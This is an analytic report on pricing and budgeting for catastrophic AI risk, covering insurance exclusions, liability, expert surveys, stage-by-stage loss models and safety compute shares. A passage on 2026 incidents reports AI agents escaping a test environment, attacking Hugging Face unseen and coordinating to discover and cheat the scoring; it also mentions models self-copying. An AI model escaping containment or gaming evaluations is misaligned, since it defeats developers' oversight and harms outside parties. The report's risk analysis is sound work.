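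Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that act with little or no human supervision, lies in "silent" cover. This is cover under ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI, so insurers may have to pay for losses they never charged for. In a survey at Lloyd's of London, nearly half of the underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

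Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. But the largest losses seem to be growing. Early cases involved matters such as a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot had invented. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in its AI search results, and companies faced lawsuits over deaths. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that the tail of the loss distribution is getting heavier. A few lawsuits cannot establish that, especially before courts have decided them, and Trout and colleagues admit that the data on incident rates is too noisy for strong conclusions.

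The evidence for the danger of correlated failure is better, because three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Private insurers are expected to cope, with difficulty, with catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, but to offer almost no cover above about $50 billion.

One worst-case scenario is a disaster that does about $100 billion of direct damage and then costs the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. Insurers would suddenly stop covering AI, businesses would stop using it and investors would sell. Insurers similarly withdrew terrorism cover after the September 2001 attacks, and some airlines and building projects stopped because their loans required it.

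The 2001 attacks do not support an estimate of trillions in losses. On Trout and colleagues' own figures, the attacks destroyed about $56 billion in lives and property in today's money, and the total loss was about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. At the same multiple, $100 billion in direct damage would mean a total loss of $270 billion. They can reply that the government stepped in after 2001, and that AI now accounts for far more investment than air travel or tall-building construction did then. A loss of trillions may be possible, but it depends mainly on how far an investment boom would collapse, which an insurance market could do little to prevent.

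Liability is also limited in this scenario because courts usually don't compensate people for purely financial losses when their bodies and property were unharmed. A developer that paid for the whole $100 billion would still owe little or nothing for the trillions in lost output.

### The insurance market at the end of 2026

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An article in the National Law Review describes three for general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. The first excludes bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as defamation. The second excludes only injuries such as defamation, and the third excludes bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

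By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, published in November. Filing an exclusion gives an insurer the option to use it, but few had used theirs by then. AIG and Chubb, two of the largest insurers, are among those that have this option.

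Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in an October 2026 letter that the exclusions would be a "backward step". It will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Brokers work for the buyers of insurance, so their interest on this issue conflicts with the insurers'.

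Policies written specifically for AI are small compared with the largest developers' possible liabilities, which insurers that specialise in AI estimate at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering insuring itself with investors' money. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". Trout and colleagues think that if insurers share data and agree on standards, they could offer billions of dollars of cover to businesses that use AI agents by 2030.

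Buyers also have to check what the new policies cover. Bloomberg Law's article describes some that apply only to a model the client has declared in advance, used for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the client cannot explain. Few users could explain a large AI model, and this exclusion would remove cover for the unexpected behaviour they most need to insure.

Some industry officials have called on the US government to provide a liability backstop. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurance could help enforce the voluntary safety agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. If executives ignored a safety problem that employees had reported internally, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. That would give executives a reason to act on reports,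 but also a reason to discourage employees from writing them.

Anthropic told prospective shareholders much the same as the insurers. It published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. Another article in the National Law Review quotes its warning that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the damage. Anthropic calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and says that it may be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so the warning doesn't show how likely such a loss is. But Anthropic has told investors that they may have to bear an uninsured loss, up to the value of their shares.

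### Losses beyond any payer

US property and liability insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, Trout reports, and it has to cover hurricanes, fires and everything else they insure. The $1 trillion loss in the example would use up nearly all of it, so no arrangement of private policies could pay for it without leaving other policyholders unprotected.

Developers can have good incentives even if nobody could pay for a disaster in full. Weil's damages and a risk-based government fee both make the developer pay before the disaster. But ten years of fees at $0.9 billion a year would cover less than 1% of the loss, so governments would still have to borrow the rest or leave victims without help.

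### Causation

A developer pays only if someone can show that its system caused the harm. This may be possible when a company's own agent breaks into a hospital's computers. It is much harder when a criminal uses several companies' models to plan an attack, or when a new virus spreads for months before anyone suspects that AI helped make it. Investigators still disagree about the origin of Covid-19.

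If victims of the $1 trillion loss could prove the link only a quarter of the time, the disaster would add $25 million a year to the developer's expected cost instead of $100 million. Courts sometimes respond to this problem by shifting the burden of proof to the defendant. They could also quadruple damages in the cases that succeed, but that would achieve nothing if the disaster had already bankrupted the developer.

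Trout and colleagues say that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal use of AI, and that insurance cannot replace law enforcement. Trout adds that making developers and insurers carry the cost works poorly when the harm spreads thinly over many people or appears only years later. His strongest example in favor of it is an identifiable accident at a known company, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers during testing and commits crimes before its developer can stop it.

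### Extinction

The threat of damages gives developers no reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. They have other reasons to avoid it, since they would die too, but they would weigh only their own deaths. Trout accepts that nobody can insure extinction commercially, but he argues that insurers who reduce the risk of smaller catastrophes will also reduce the risk of extinction if the two have common causes. That is plausible for an AI system that escapes its developer's control, since a minor escape and a fatal one might begin with the same security failure. It is less plausible for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do irreparable harm, because insurers would have no small accidents to learn from.

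A government could charge developers a yearly fee for the risk. If each life is valued at $10 million, the fee for a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone in the United States would be $3.4 billion.

The largest developers could afford that. If the probability were 1 in 1,000, the fee would be $3.4 trillion a year, more than any company's annual revenue, and charging it would amount to a ban.

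## How likely and how large the losses could be

Almost every way of setting a budget, including a fee on developers, depends on someone's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers have tried to improve on opinion alone by surveying large numbers of experts, modelling particular disasters stage by stage, and studying incidents that stopped short of disaster.

### Surveys of AI researchers

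AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the best-known survey, which the Californian research group has run four times since 2016. The group collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

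The main question in the latest survey was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in the 2023 survey. Richard Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the latest answers ranged from 1% to 25%.

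A budget needs a yearly risk, but this question has no time limit. A 10% chance is about 0.1% a year if spread over a century and about 1% a year if spread over a decade. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked a version limited to the next 100 years, and IFLScience reports that the typical answer was still 5%. Respondents may think nearly all the danger falls within a century, or may have paid little attention to the limit.

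Wording affects other answers. The typical respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the same chance for the automation of every occupation at 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap between such similar-sounding events. On extinction, the share of respondents in 2023 who gave it more than a 10% chance ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the question. This much smaller effect doesn't support the headline of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticises the framing. Framing can still matter, because a direct question about extinction doesn't show how prominent the worry is. When a separate study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk.

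The low response rate is harder to dismiss. If the 90% who didn't answer would have given 5% on average, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6% instead of 18%. After the 2023 survey, AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but this doesn't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. Bias could also run the other way, because AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

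Survey estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% when the audience of a public event at Harvard was asked an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and the change in wording may also have affected the answers. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university gave 60% to 80%, others thought the risk was low, and some declined to give a figure because too little is known.

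### Experts and trained forecasters

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute held between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The institute compares AI experts with trained forecasters, whom it calls superforecasters because they have done well on short-term questions. It defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start (roughly 800 million) dying within five years.

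The institute asked about this event both with and without assuming a particular pace of AI progress by 2030. In its slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The estimates that assume no particular pace come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

| Median estimate that AI causes such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
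|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Trained forecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who quoted the 10% figure without its condition would double the experts' estimate for the century. The general relationship is

overall risk = P(rapid) × risk if rapid + P(slow) × risk if slow.

If these were the only two scenarios, the experts' overall 5% would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, since 0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 2% = 5%. Their figures for 2030 and 2050 would imply about a 25% chance. Group medians need not follow this formula, so these are only rough checks.

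Forecasts can also depend on unstated assumptions about policy. A commenter on Hanania's article suggested that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to restrict the technology. If the experts' 5% estimate already assumes that new safety measures will halve the risk, the risk without those measures is 10%. An official deciding whether to pay for them should use the 10% figure.

A much smaller event is far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median forecaster gave 70%. Members of the public gave 35%. Experts and forecasters also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures (62% × 25%) gives about a 16% chance by that year. But at the value of life used earlier, 50 deaths are equivalent to only a two-hundredth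 of the $100 billion threshold, so a high probability of this event doesn't imply a high expected cost.

The institute also asked experts about ordinary cybercrime. Losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. For 2031, the median expert predicts $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference would come from many separate frauds, so planners could include it in a prevention budget without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

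Discussion does little to close the larger gap. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried group, all experts in the field, put it at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly trained forecasters, put it at 0.12%. The sceptics' figure was low partly because of the definition. When the institute asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the worried group's rose to 32%.

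### How earlier forecasts fared

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022, which it describes in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known.

Both the experts and the trained forecasters underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the forecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the forecasters gave them 9.7%. But both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not too cautious about technology in general.

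These results do not show whose view of catastrophe to trust. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no correlation between a person's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. That rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The same rule would score almost perfectly on a disaster expected once in a thousand years, until the disaster happened.

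The forecasters have since become more pessimistic about the near term. In 2022 they gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill 10% of humanity by 2030, and their 2026 estimate was ten times as high. The experts' estimate barely changed, from 0.35% to 0.3%. Their estimate for the whole century fell from 12% to 5%, even though AI had progressed faster than they expected. But the institute surveyed different experts in the two years, so the drop may not mean that any of them changed their mind.

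### The Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) give the highest near-term estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 categories of AI risk, each rating the severity only of risks in their own field. To answer the question "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" (as reproduced by MIT FutureTech), they divided 100 points among five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

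Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage to society on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such harm between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments add no measures specific to AI. The highest average estimate was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and the average for cyberattacks and weapons was 21.0%.

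These figures need a lot of care in a budget because the two measurable thresholds are far apart. At $10 million a life, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion financial threshold. A 21.5% chance over five years implies an expected cost of $4.3 billion a year if the loss is $100 billion, and $430 billion a year if it is a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds might not be equivalent and that experts may have pictured different harms. The scale also has a gap, because "severe" financial loss stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose whichever level seemed closer.

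It is tempting to combine the 18 risks. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading. They did not ask for a combined probability, and the risks overlap. For example, a virus engineered with AI's help counts under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If one underlying event produced every catastrophe, the combined chance could be as low as 21.5%.

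The two 2026 panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance to a far more severe harm from just one category of risk, over a slightly shorter time. This may be partly because the Delphi study counted damage to society and slow, spread-out losses, whereas the institute asked about a single event. Averages are also higher than medians when a minority gives very high answers, and specialists may overrate the danger they study. The sizes of these effects are unknown, so a finance ministry should not treat the Delphi percentages as frequencies. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief.

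The experts also estimated the risks if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. The average estimate fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities, from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers, and by 8 points to 9% for AI that pursues unintended goals. No risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the efforts unspecified, so each expert may have imagined a different programme, and nobody can calculate what each point of reduction would cost.

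### Modelling a loss stage by stage

To build a risk model, an analyst writes a scenario, divides it into stages, and estimates the probability of each stage with and without AI, along with the loss from the final outcome. This breaks one overall judgement into smaller ones that specialists can dispute separately.

Writing the scenario may be the hardest part of estimating the losses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those somebody has imagined and those nobody has imagined. An estimate based on history covers only the first group. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues want teams to keep writing detailed scenarios, so that fewer catastrophes remain unimagined, and separate teams of insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each one.

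American terrorism insurers already do part of this. A 2024 government questionnaire described a fictional radioactive bomb in central Atlanta, specifying the street corner, hour and wind, and asked insurers to estimate their losses. Such details make a loss easier to price. They also make a scenario more convincing but less probable, since each one is another thing that has to happen. This seems a good reason to keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend.

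Here is an invented example, in which criminals cause a long regional blackout that costs $50 billion.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance that attackers enter a power company's network | 10% | 15% |
| Chance that they then reach the systems controlling supply | 10% | 15% |
| Chance that operators then fail to prevent a long blackout | 5% | 5% |
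| Blackouts expected per year | 0.002 | 0.00675 |
| Expected cost per year | $100 million | $337.5 million |

AI adds $237.5 million a year. None of the inputs rises by more than half, but three such rises multiply the total by 3.4.

The inputs to a risk model are uncertain, and they go out of date. The research organisation RAND reported in 2024 that, in an exercise it ran, access to a language model made little difference to teams planning a fictional biological attack. A risk model that still used this result in 2026 would be relying on evidence about language models several generations old.

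Suppose the analyst thinks that each of the five with-AI inputs, counting the $50 billion loss, could be up to three times too high or too low, with 90% confidence. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is wider by the power √5:

3^√5 ≈ 11.7.

The expected cost then lies between $29 million and $3.9 billion a year. Its average is about $1 billion, three times the central estimate of $337.5 million, because an error that triples the cost changes it by more dollars than an error that divides it by three. An official who budgeted on the central estimate would leave out two-thirds of the expected cost. If a single mistake affected every input in the same direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 243 (3⁵).

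A computer can turn the central estimates into a distribution of losses by simulating many years. Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula in which the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the random number of events and each Z is the random size of one of them. At 0.00675 blackouts a year, 100,000 simulated years contain about 675 blackouts, and the chance of at least one in ten years is 6.5%.

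The estimated chance of the worst losses depends on the distribution the analyst chooses for Z. The simplest version of the formula uses an exponential distribution, in which large losses quickly become rare. If the average blackout costs $50 billion, the chance that one costs more than $1 trillion is then about 1 in 500 million. That chance is about 1 in 465 under a heavy-tailed distribution with the same average, in which the chance of exceeding a given loss is inversely proportional to the loss raised to the power 1.5. The two models have the same expected cost but would lead to very different reserves.

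### The chance that the model is wrong

Even a careful model may contain a mistake that its error range does not cover. Before an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954, physicists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. The physicists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a formula for this problem in 2010. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

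P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million a year, a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The total is

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011,

which is 11 times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

The correction matters much less for high estimates, and it can lower them. If an estimate of 10% has a 30% chance of being based on a bad argument, and the risk would be 0.1% in that case, the corrected estimate is about 7%. Doubts about the surveys above are therefore a reason to reduce their figures somewhat, but doubts about a claim of near-perfect safety can raise the estimated risk many times over. Someone still has to guess P(not A) and the risk that would remain if the argument were flawed, but a regulator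 can use the formula to test a claim. If a flawed argument would leave a 1% risk, a developer cannot show that it meets a limit of 0.01% unless the regulator is at least 99% sure that the argument is sound.

### The 2026 incidents and near misses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Insider.gr reports that the researchers running the test did not know this was happening, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises an investigation by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it.

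The incident is strong evidence about the early stages of a disaster but weak evidence about the later ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst had estimated a 5% chance in any year that agents would escape a test, a 20% chance that their developer would fail to notice in time, a 1% chance that they would then do enormous damage, and a 10% chance that nobody could stop them. The product is 1 in 100,000. The first two stages have now happened, so until developers improve their controls, the analyst might put both near 100%, which raises the product to about 1 in 1,000. But these agents were trying to get a better score, not to cause damage, and people regained control. Halving both later probabilities for these reasons gives about 1 in 4,000, still 25 times the original estimate.

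The number of agents should not affect this calculation much. They were working on the same evaluation and communicating with one another, so the 700 attackers count as one incident rather than 700 independent ones. An analyst would also need to know how many comparable tests ran without an escape, since one failure in a hundred tests implies a far higher rate than one in a million.

Aviation shows the value of learning quickly from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after the same misunderstanding, and United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and controllers and sent warnings to the whole industry. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports does not show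 how often near misses occur.

Nuclear regulators go further and put a probability on each near miss. For every serious malfunction at an American reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates the chance that it would have led to core damage, given the safety systems that were still working. Adding up these chances and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimate of the accident rate:

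accident rate = sum of the chances of escalation ÷ reactor-years.

Five malfunctions in 100 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of escalating to core damage, imply one such accident in 20,000 reactor-years. An analyst can estimate this long before any reactor melts down, but the warning only helps if people act on it. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the signs but recovered in time. Two years later the same sequence at Three Mile Island ended in a partial meltdown.

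Nobody yet knows how likely an AI escape is to become a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance that a malfunction becomes a meltdown because they know which pumps and valves stand in between and how often each one fails. With four AI escapes a year, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.04% if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming one, and about 4% if each has a 1 in 100 chance. Collecting more incident reports would establish how many escapes occur, but not how likely each is to become a catastrophe.

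The incidents came too late to influence the surveys. AI Impacts collected its answers in 2024, Saeri and colleagues collected theirs in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey a month before the July attack. Some of the institute's forecasters had expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. They would not necessarily raise their estimates now, because they had already counted on such a warning, but those estimates also depend on governments responding as they predicted.

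### Comparing the estimates

| Who answered | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Audience at Harvard | Almost the same event | No limit | Mean 50.5% |
| Worried experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 20% |
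| Sceptics in the same project | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030; by 2100 | Median 0.3%; 5% |
| Trained forecasters, same survey | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030; by 2100 | Median 0.1%; 2.4% |
| AI experts, same survey | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Median 62% |
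| Delphi experts, no new measures | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Delphi experts, pragmatic measures | The same harm | 2025–2030 | Mean 12% |

Some of these differences would barely change a budget. In the earlier example of three policies, a $300 billion restriction on AI became better than $10 billion of resilience once the yearly chance of everyone in the country dying passed about 1 in 4,500. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population counts for about a tenth as much as one that kills everyone. The 2026 experts' estimate for 2030 is therefore equivalent to a 1 in 15,000 yearly chance of everyone dying, and the trained forecasters' estimate to 1 in 45,000. Both are below 1 in 4,500, so resilience is the better choice on either estimate.

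The speed of AI progress matters more. If progress is rapid, the experts' 1% by 2030 is equivalent to about 1 in 4,500 a year, the point at which restriction does as well as the other policy. If progress is slow, their figure is equivalent to about 1 in 56,000 a year. An official choosing between the two policies would learn more from good measurements of progress than from another attempt to make experts and forecasters agree.

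The gap between the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried experts' 20% matters mainly for budgets far above the $10 billion in the earlier break-even test. The most useful change a ministry could make to the Delphi study would be to ask the same experts to estimate the chance of a million deaths separately from the chance of a $100 billion loss, since the expected cost differs a hundredfold between the two outcomes.

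## What is spent on safety and what the money buys

Even if officials agreed on the size of the risk, they would still need to know how much a given sum would reduce it. They can learn little from current spending, because most of it is probably done by companies, which rarely publish the figures and do not agree on what counts as safety.

### Public and philanthropic money

Governments fund small institutes that test advanced models and study their dangers. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best funded, had about £66 million a year in 2025. Congress gave the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million for 2024, and Canada committed C$50 million over five years. The largest private funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), gave roughly $64 million to AI safety in 2024, according to outside tallies.

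These four sources total about $170 million a year, about a sixth of the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley proposed for AI safety in the United States alone. The total omits smaller institutes, other donors and university research.

Developers' own budgets matter more because they are much larger. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to accounts cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). One percent of spending at that rate is about $220 million a year, more than the four public and philanthropic budgets combined.

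### What developers have promised and reported

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company disbanded the team doing this research in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

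The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be about 1% of the total by 2027.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers proposed that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The voluntary White House agreement of September 2026 sets no such minimum. Gan points out that it commits companies to monitoring, internal controls and audits but doesn't specify how much computing power should go to safety research.

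Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 17, 2026) gives the clearest recent figure. About 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research from July 13 to July 20 went to safety work. The estimate covers only that week and depends on best-effort labels. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear in its draft prospectus but gave no spending figure.

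The safety compute share, the fraction of a developer's computing power that goes to safety work, means little without its denominator.

| Source | What counts as safety | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | Research on controlling AI much smarter than people | Computing power secured by July 2023 | 20% |
| Bengio and others' proposal, 2024 | Safety and ethical use | Research and development budget, including staff | At least a third |
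| Anthropic's estimate, July 2026 | Work that mainly serves safety | Computing power used for AI research | About 6% |
| Gan's starting assumption | Research that lowers the danger from AI | All computing power | 5% |

Gan's 5% of computing power for safety is more generous than Anthropic's 6%. He assumes that research on stronger models takes another 50%, so safety gets 5 of every 55 units of research computing power, or about 9%.

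### What counts as safety work

A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* that Anthropic classified work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and therefore called its estimate conservative.

Suppose 6 of every 100 units of research computing power mainly serve safety, 14 serve both purposes equally and 80 mainly serve capability. Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6%. Splitting the shared work evenly would give 13%, and counting all of it as safety would give 20%. A company could therefore more than triple its reported share without changing its research.

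Measuring safety spending by its share of computing power also leaves out staff costs. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise. In a hypothetical research budget of $8 billion for computing and $2 billion for staff, safety might receive 6% of the computing money and 20% of the staff money. The total would be $0.88 billion, or 8.8% of the budget, which is about a quarter of the share Bengio and his colleagues proposed.

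Reporters disagree about what one of Anthropic's figures, 12%, measures. Soni and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as the safety share of research that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research computing power that AI-driven work used, which would not measure safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* combines the 6% and 12% figures into a range for "safety monitoring", a narrower activity than safety research. Until Anthropic's wording makes clear what the 12% measures, a budget analyst should use only the 6%.

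Outside auditors could make the figures more comparable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the user, model, data and other details of every computing job, then publish how much went to advancing capabilities. They argue that basic logging could not verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel work, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. That error might be tolerable for the rule in their example, which cuts capability research from 66% of computing power to 20%. But if it means six percentage points, it is as large as the whole safety share Anthropic reported.

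### How extra computing power could lower the risk

Gan uses the 18-month scenario from his work on risk ceilings to estimate what a larger safety share might achieve. At full speed, the developer gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to research on stronger models and 5% to safety research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

As before, safety knowledge, S, multiplies each month's risk by e^(−S). With s as safety's share of all computing power,

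monthly growth of S = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)].

When a developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, each month of research lowers all later risk by about 8%. Half of what the developer learns comes from studying models it already runs, which takes no dedicated computing power. The other half depends on dedicated computing power and has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share to 20% speeds up learning by only 50%.

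Gan then lets a regulator take computing power from customers, reducing the value they receive over the 18 months by up to 11.5%, equivalent to about two months of service. The result depends on when the developer uses this computing power.

| Safety's share of computing power | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of the capability gain, then 5% | 52.1% |
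| More than a third at first, then falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

Early safety research does more good because it reduces the risk in every later month. It also takes less away from customers, since the developer has fewer chips and weaker models at the start. Spending the same budget early instead of evenly lowers the chance of catastrophe by 6.7 percentage points without taking more from customers.

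If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14% instead of 51%. Gan adds up the monthly risks into a total, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The extra safety research removes a little under half of H whatever the starting risk, lowering it from 1.39 to 0.71 in the 75% case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the 25% case.

Larger sacrifices lower the risk by less per unit given up. If customers give up 34.5% of the value of their services, the best policy Gan found lowers the risk from 75% to about 34% when capability research can also give up computing power. The first 11.5% lowers the risk by 24 points, and the next 23% lowers it by only 17.

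### Whether customers or research should pay

Computing power for safety research can also come from capability research, which develops stronger models. This delays each new model, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but exposes the world to each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's central case the benefit of the extra time is larger than the harm of the longer exposure, so a unit of safety research removes 25% more risk if its computing power comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

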